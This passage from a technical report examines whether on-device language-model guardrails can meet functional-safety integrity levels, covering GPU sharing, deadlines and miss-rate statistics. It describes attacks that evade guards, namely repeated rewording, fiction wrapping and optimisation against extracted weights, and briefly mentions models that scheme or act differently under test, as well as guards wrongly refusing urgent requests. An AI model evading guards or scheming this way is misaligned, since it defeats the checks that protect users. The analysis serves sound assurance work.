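|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Nothing strictly; it lets programs run side by side | A100, Jetson Orin Nano, AGX Orin |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Compute units and memory, in hardware | A100 |
| Green Contexts | Compute units only | Jetson Orin Nano, AGX Orin |

The A100 is a data-centre GPU, and the Jetson boards don't support MIG. Martín and colleagues tested six image-recognition models. For each model, they found the highest rate at which it never finished late, then kept one copy at that rate while gradually increasing the load from a second copy.

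Dividing the Orin Nano's GPU in half reduced each model's highest rate by 38% to 45%. The largest model, for example, went from 33 images a second to 18. This reduction applies even when the other half is idle. The first copy of a model still finished late when the second copy was busy. Together they pushed the board close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock dropped to about half its maximum speed, which would roughly double the time arithmetic takes.

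On the AGX Orin, which can draw up to 50 watts, the researchers kept the same number of compute units per copy and fixed the clock at the Nano's top speed. Late results then almost disappeared. MIG did about as well on the A100, but the largest models still finished late at high rates.

Because the two models share hardware, the power limit can be a common cause of failure. One drop in clock speed can make both models late, even if they use different compute units and make different mistakes. Freedom from interference, as exida defines it, doesn't cover such shared causes, so the models would still need a dependent failure analysis before they could split an integrity level.

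The AGX Orin result may not hold for language models, which Martín and colleagues didn't test. Green Contexts leave memory and its connections shared, and generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth. MIG wouldn't fully solve this because it can't control bandwidth accurately, according to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM*.

### SlackDrive and the cost of a fixed share

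A fixed share costs something even when nothing goes wrong, because the task model can't use the time that the check leaves free. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*, show how valuable that time can be. They ran a driving model on 10,439 simulated scenes with three fixed settings for how many image tokens it processes:

| Image tokens | Normal time per plan | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
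|---|---|---|
| 135 | 54 ms | about 1,560 |
| 432 | 84 ms | about 500 |
| All | 226 ms | about 175 |

Suppose reserving time for a checker forced the driving model to use 432 tokens instead of all of them. The checker would have to prevent about 325 of the 500 collisions, or 65%, to make up for the loss.

SlackDrive chooses the setting before each plan. It divides the time the last plan took by the normal time for that setting, and keeps a running average and spread of this ratio. It then picks the setting with the best expected driving score among those that satisfy

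- normal time × (average slowdown + margin × spread) ≤ time limit

If recent plans took 1.5 times as long as normal and the margin adds 0.3, the three settings should take at most 97, 151 and 407 milliseconds. With a limit of 180 milliseconds, SlackDrive would choose 432 tokens.

Pei and colleagues tested SlackDrive on 4,966 scenes with a changing load, and gave late plans a score of zero. With a 250-millisecond limit, SlackDrive scored 97.2 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 95.2 for the best fixed setting. Its overall driving score was 85.9, compared with 81.1. But when the load jumped at random, recent delays didn't predict the next one, and SlackDrive did worse than the best fixed setting.

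These results are a good argument against a fixed share for the task model, but they don't show that the check needs no minimum share. A designer can reserve 65 milliseconds for the check, as in the earlier schedule, and let the task model use the 40 milliseconds that a normal check leaves free. The device then has to be able to take that time back quickly when the check needs it. In Mei and colleagues' work, pauses took up to about 4 milliseconds in 99% of cases, because the GPU finishes any work it has already received. The designer has to add this delay to the check's run time.

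Adjusting the check itself to the load is riskier. *RAMS* (Khemani, Leri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that switches to a smaller object detector when the device is busy, but keeps a larger one for half a second after detecting a pedestrian or cyclist. The smallest detector found pedestrians and cyclists in only 24% of the frames that contained them, so in the other 76% its output could not prompt a switch back to a larger detector. Khemani and colleagues state that this safety rule isn't a formal guarantee under ISO 26262.

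### Long answers, heat and streaming

Nobody knows in advance how long a language model's answer will be, so a deadline for the whole answer is hard to plan for. *SLICE* (2025) translates deadlines into limits on the time to the first token and the time per token. The safety check may have to wait for the longest piece of the task model's work that the device can't interrupt. On the hypothetical device from the first section, that wait is up to 25 milliseconds if the task model can pause between tokens, but up to 1.5 seconds if it processes a 500-token prompt in one piece.

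Mei and colleagues split both phases into pieces that averaged 2.3 milliseconds on the smallest Jetson, which made the whole run take about 4% longer. Zhang and Ma still consider long prompts an open problem for larger models.

A longer answer also gives the guard more text to process, so the guard's run time has no upper bound unless the designer limits length. If the prompt and the answer are limited to 500 tokens each, the 1-billion-parameter guard needs at most 1 second on the hypothetical device. The reservation also has to cover the number of checks that can arrive together, including bursts of escalated cases.

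Heat slows the chip, so the check takes longer than that second. If the guard slowed as much as the iPhone in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, its check would take 1.7 seconds. *Mixed-criticality scheduling upon varying-speed multiprocessors* (Guo and Baruah, 2014) studies scheduling on processors whose speed changes unpredictably. A cautious designer would plan the check for the chip's lowest speed and let the task model use whatever compute is left when the chip runs faster. The designer can also fix the clock at a speed the device can sustain, as Martín and colleagues did, but then the task model is slower even when the device is cool.

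A streaming check, which judges the answer while the task model writes it, has to keep up with 40 tokens a second on the hypothetical device. If the guard reads every token separately, the processor has to fetch the guard's 0.5 GB of weights each time, which takes 8 milliseconds and slows writing to 30 tokens a second. If the guard reads 20 tokens at once, it needs only 20 milliseconds per block, and writing slows to about 38 tokens a second. However, the device must hold each block until the guard approves it, so the text appears about half a second later. In both cases, the guard has to keep its earlier results in memory to avoid rereading the whole answer.

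If the guard falls behind, the device should pause the task model rather than skip a block.

### What a designer can guarantee today

The designer of a car or industrial controller can guarantee memory and processor time for a short rule layer. Engineers can calculate the longest time the layer could take to run, and a real-time operating system can reserve that time. The guarantee is most convincing if the rule layer runs on a separate controller with its own memory, clock and power supply, because the task model then can't slow it down.

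If a guard model shares memory with the task model, the designer can only measure how often the guard model is late. The test should use a hot device, the longest permitted prompts and a task model that generates text continuously. If a check runs ten times a second and is never late in an hour of testing, those 36,000 runs show only that it is probably late less than once in 12,000 runs, which still allows about three late checks an hour. Other software running on the device or hotter weather could make late checks more frequent.

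A phone can tolerate this uncertainty if its messaging and payment functions won't run without a verdict from the safety check. A robot arm or a moving car can't rely on that safeguard to stop it in time, so its time-critical check should run on the separate controller.

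## Can a language model guardrail carry an integrity level?

When a component can't meet any integrity level, the monitor guarding it usually has to meet the full required level itself. A rule layer on a separate controller can do this for a speed limit or a stopping distance, but not for harmful text. For harmful text, the monitor would have to be a learned guardrail, such as a guard model or a probe.

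In tests, some guard models miss few enough harmful cases to meet the failure limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. But that limit applies to failures in real use, and every level also requires evidence of how carefully engineers specified, built and checked the component. Nobody has yet shown how to supply all of that evidence for a language model.

### Targets per hour and per demand

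IEC 61508 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour for a safety function that has to act more than once a year. If the function has to act less often, the standard instead limits the chance that it fails when a dangerous situation arises (a "demand").

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | below 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 1 in 100 |
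| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | below 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | below 1 in 10,000 |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* offers these figures to AI designers as a rough guide. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) give examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where door control is SIL 3 and the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, is SIL 4.

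For a guardrail, a demand is a case that it should stop, so its failure rate per demand is its miss rate. Earlier sections described the tests behind these figures:

| Guardrail | Cases it should have stopped | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Unsafe texts | about 4% |
| LiteLMGuard | Harmful prompts, direct and disguised | about 6% |
| Google's probe with ten-token windows | Short requests for help with cyberattacks | 8.6% |
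| The same probe | Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% |
| Claude Code's two-stage guard | Actions the user hadn't authorised | 17% |
| MobileGrail | Violations by a phone agent | about 20% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | Harmful prompts | about 26% |

Three of the seven rates are below 10%, the SIL 1 limit per demand. None is below 1%, the limit for SIL 2.

The limits per demand are also the wrong ones for most assistants. Someone who makes 50 requests a day, one in a thousand of them harmful, confronts the guardrail with about 18 harmful requests a year, so the hourly limits apply. Morikawa and Matsubara adapt a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors, that converts an hourly limit into a limit per case:

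- highest acceptable miss rate = L / D

The highest miss rate allowed is L/D, where L is the limit on dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. Eighteen demands a year is about 0.002 an hour, so SIL 1 allows a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ / 0.002, or 0.5%. The best guardrail in the table has a miss rate eight times as high. For an agent that met one harmful case an hour, SIL 1 would allow one miss in 100,000 cases.

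A well-trained task model refuses many harmful requests itself, which lowers D. But engineers can't use those refusals to justify relaxing the limit, because the task model has no grade.

### Why a benchmark rate isn't a failure rate in use

A miss rate holds only for a particular mix of requests. The guard in the earlier slang example missed 5.9% of harmful requests when a tenth of them were in unfamiliar slang. If that share grew to three tenths, the same guard would miss 15.7% and no longer meet the SIL 1 figure for failures per demand.

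The main guidance on AI in safety functions is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It explains that testing can't give a hard upper limit on a learned component's error rate. Testers can calculate a confidence interval, but only if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. The guidance also recommends adding cases of rare events with severe consequences. This is a good way to find dangerous misses, but testers must then reweight the results to match how often such events occur in use before comparing them with a safety integrity level.

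A benchmark also tests the guard alone, while a SIL covers the whole safety function, from reading the input to blocking the action. Suppose a guard misses 4% of harmful cases and delivers its verdict too late in 7% of the rest. If the device goes ahead without a verdict, the function fails in 10.7% of harmful cases, which is above the SIL 1 limit.

Every phone of the same model also runs the same guard. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* points out that differences between human operators give some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way. Identical guards don't have that protection, because a phrase that gets past one gets past all of them. A rare miss can then become common if a popular post spreads the phrase.

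### How many tests a claim needs

If a guard misses a share p of harmful cases, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, testers need enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

- n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed with no misses | Harmful cases needed with one miss |
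|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (SIL 1) | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

Shieldstral missed four of 100 unsafe texts, which gives 95% confidence that it misses less than about 9% of such texts. That would just satisfy the per-demand limit for SIL 1 if the 100 texts were representative of real use.

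Collecting 30,000 harmful test cases is much harder than running them. At 0.7 seconds per test, the 1-billion-parameter guard on the hypothetical device would finish in about six hours. If one request in a thousand is harmful, testers would need about 30 million requests from ordinary use to find 30,000 harmful ones. Ten thousand people making 50 requests a day would produce 30 million in two months, and someone would then have to find the harmful ones without relying on the guard. Another language model could write 30,000 harmful prompts much faster, but if it only reworded a hundred ideas, the result would be closer to a hundred independent tests.

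The hourly targets take even longer. SIL 1 needs about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years on one device or less than two weeks on a thousand devices. SIL 4 needs about 300 million hours.

IEC 61508 lets engineers use a record of past operation as evidence, an argument called "proven in use". Morikawa and Matsubara explain that the software and the chip must stay exactly the same throughout, and that the record must cover a long period, such as a year or more. Retraining the guard can introduce new misses, so the record has to start again each time. A phone maker who updates the guard every few months would never complete it.

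### Attackers don't choose cases at random

The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the tests. An attacker instead keeps changing a request until one version gets through. If each version has a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is

- 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A guard that misses one harmful case in 10,000 is right at the SIL 4 limit. An attacker who blindly tries 10,000 versions has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through, and that version will then work every time. The 10,000 attempts would take less than two hours on the hypothetical device. Someone who has extracted the guard's weights from the phone can measure which changes lower its score and will usually need far fewer attempts.

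A guardrail can do well on direct requests and still fail under attack. Llama Guard 2 stopped all 50 direct requests in one of LiteLMGuard's test sets, which shows with 95% confidence that it misses less than 6% of such requests. But when an attack wrapped the same 50 requests in fiction, it missed 48 of them. Testing thousands more direct requests would not have predicted this failure.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates safety, which prevents a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. SIL targets come from safety engineering and don't measure how well a guard withstands someone searching for its weaknesses. A maker would do better to measure this by reporting how many attempts or how much time an attack takes to succeed.

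### Why running the same check twice adds nothing

A guard's misses are mostly systematic failures. For example, a guard that misclassifies a message because of a slang word will misclassify the same message again. Engineers can eliminate such failures only by changing the design or the way the system is built or used.

Running a guard three times on each text doesn't normally lower its miss rate, because a trained model normally gives the same verdict on the same text. If the guard has a 4% miss rate, the rate after three runs is still 4%, and the check takes 2.1 seconds instead of 0.7. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.0064%, which would satisfy the SIL 4 limit per demand, but the multiplication is valid only if the runs fail independently. Repetition does help against random hardware errors, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists computing a result three times and taking a vote as one form of redundancy.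 If the guard's answers vary at random, a vote can also settle some borderline cases, but it can't correct the verdict on a phrase that the guard consistently misclassifies.

The guidance therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity. Developers can use different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware, or define the problem differently for each model. The guidance describes separately trained models as unlikely to be wrong on the same cases, which is too optimistic for language models because the judges in Yang's experiment had many misses in common.

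Even a very low miss rate wouldn't earn an ASIL by itself, because ISO 26262 asks for rigorous development rather than a measured error rate. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through the verification and testing methods that the standard recommends and estimated how many remain usable for machine learning, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones:

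| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A language model guard has no complete specification and no inner logic that people can read, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can be applied to it.

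Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications because they don't accept the training set as a substitute for a specification. The training set is always incomplete and often contains too few of the dangerous cases. A partial specification for a guard might state that adding a greeting to a harmful request must never change the verdict to "safe". Testers could check this on thousands of prompts, but that wouldn't prove it for every prompt.

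For some models, a mathematical proof can give stronger assurance. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe certificates which guarantee that a model's output stays the same for any change to the input below a certain size. If the guaranteed range is too small, the system can switch to a fallback. However, a certificate does not show that the output is correct. An attacker can also rewrite the whole request, which is a much larger change than the certificate covers. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes scaling such guarantees to large networks as a remaining challenge.

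### What the standards for AI components contain

Older functional safety standards mostly leave AI out, and some forbid it. Morikawa and Matsubara note that IEC 61508 doesn't recommend AI for correcting faults.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 groups AI components into three classes. Class I components can follow the existing standards. Class II components need additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III components, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the guidance, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. A guard model's class would depend on whether its developers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to demonstrate them.

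A second scale describes how the system uses the component. At level A1, AI can make automatic decisions within a safety function, as a guard model does if its verdict alone blocks a dangerous action. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. This includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical, such as a guard model added to a rule layer that already meets the required grade. Level D is for AI that is fully separate from the safety function. For Class III components, the guidance offers no sufficient set of methods except at level D.

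In one monitor design described in the guidance, a safety function without AI calculates a permitted range and keeps the AI component's output within it. If the range is too narrow, the component behaves much like the safety function, and there is little point in having it. Where conventional models can't describe the outputs, the guidance also allows learned monitors, such as a smaller network that predicts how far to trust the main one. But it warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. It also requires the same level of safety whether or not a system uses AI.

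ISO/IEC's original document, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is still current. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements. The first part will set them both for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. DIN lists the second part as guidance, and the third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples. The British standards body BSI says the work also includes general considerations on how security threats affect safety.

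Car makers already have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and outputs that aren't good enough, and describes properties that a maker can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO's abstract for the draft also mentions architectural measures to control and mitigate failures, which would include a monitor or a redundant component. The specification focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

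ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects to replace it. In October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2*, which will set general requirements. Later parts could add details for specific methods.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance for all industries | Published January 2024, current |
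| ISO/IEC TS 22440, three parts | Requirements, guidance and examples | In development; comments on the draft examples closed in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for road vehicles | Published December 2024, due for revision |
| ISO 8800, parts 1 and 2 | International standard for road vehicles | Registered as new projects in October 2026 |

ISO (2026) published a specification in June on the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI.

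### Arguments over borrowing integrity levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see these as a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels (SILs) and suggest industry standards for the individual hazards behind them. They think such standards would make developers' safety processes and metrics clearer. They also acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

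One advantage of their proposal is that a SIL starts from a hazard. A phone maker would have to decide how far to reduce the risk of, say, an unauthorised payment before choosing a guardrail. Feakins and colleagues also want evidence from the whole life of a system. They compare this with aerospace, where makers rely on engineering decisions throughout development and not just on crash-free tests. A benchmark score published at launch would be far less evidence than they want.

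But a capability level determines when safeguards are necessary, while a SIL limits how often they may fail. As an example of reducing risk, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. This tenfold reduction would count as SIL 1 only if the tests represented real use, which is hard to show for a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test.

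*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) instead applies ASIL decomposition inside one network. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives data from several sensors through separate branches called encoders, which translate the data into a shared internal representation. Other parts of the network use this representation to recognise objects or produce driving commands. If the camera fails, the laser scanner's encoder should still supply enough information to continue.

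This could make the network more tolerant of a broken sensor, but it doesn't provide the independence that decomposition requires. The two paths share everything after the encoders, so a fault there affects both. In the implementation that Kirchner and colleagues outline, the paths merge even earlier. The system projects the laser data onto the camera's image, and one vision transformer processes the result. A calibration error could therefore corrupt both paths. The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work.

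Khlaaf makes the strongest case against borrowing integrity levels. Machine learning fails systematically, so methods built for random hardware failures don't suit it. For ordinary software, engineers meet a SIL with rigorous techniques such as formal verification and comprehensive testing. Many of these don't carry over to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also warns that using established safety terms without the rigour behind them can give people false confidence. Labelling a guard model "SIL 1" because it missed 4% of a benchmark would create that false confidence.

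This objection outweighs the case for grading guardrails now, but it applies less to a guard with a narrow job. Khlaaf recommends assessing AI systems for a defined operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a model that inspects welds, whose domain includes the brightness of the image, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres. A maker could define a similar domain for a guard that checks short commands in two languages for twenty car functions, and then collect representative tests. Nobody can do this for an assistant that discusses any subject. But for a domain that narrow, a rule layer can often make the checks without a learned guardrail.

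### When stopping isn't safe

A safety function has to bring the device to a safe state or keep it there. A motor can switch off, and a car can stop if a backup controller steers it somewhere safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds that the monitor of a moving system has to act while the system can still reach the safe state, because momentum can carry the system into danger after the monitor intervenes.

A chat assistant's usual safe state is refusal, which can do harm. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets might ask how many are dangerous, and a guardrail could misclassify this as a question about poisoning someone. In a car, a guardrail might block a command to stop. In such cases a false alarm is also a dangerous failure and would need its own target.

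Suppose a million phone owners each make one urgent request a year, and the guard wrongly blocks 8.4% of them, the false alarm rate that Fedorov and colleagues measured for their compressed guard. That rate is within the SIL 1 limit per demand, but it would mean 84,000 refused urgent requests a year. The true rate could be higher, because urgent requests often mention drugs, injuries or weapons. A phone maker can make refusals less harmful without improving the guard, for example by showing emergency numbers whenever the guard blocks a question about medicines.

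False alarms also give owners a reason to switch the guard off. If a share s of owners do so, and harmful requests are equally common among all owners, then

- overall miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m

Shieldstral's own miss rate, m, was about 4% of unsafe texts, but it also stopped about 27% of safe ones. If that led 10% of owners to switch it off, 13.6% of harmful requests would get past, which is above the SIL 1 limit per demand. A guard that missed 8% but annoyed so few owners that only 1% switched it off would let through 8.9%. The maker could remove the off switch, but owners might then move to an app without a guard.
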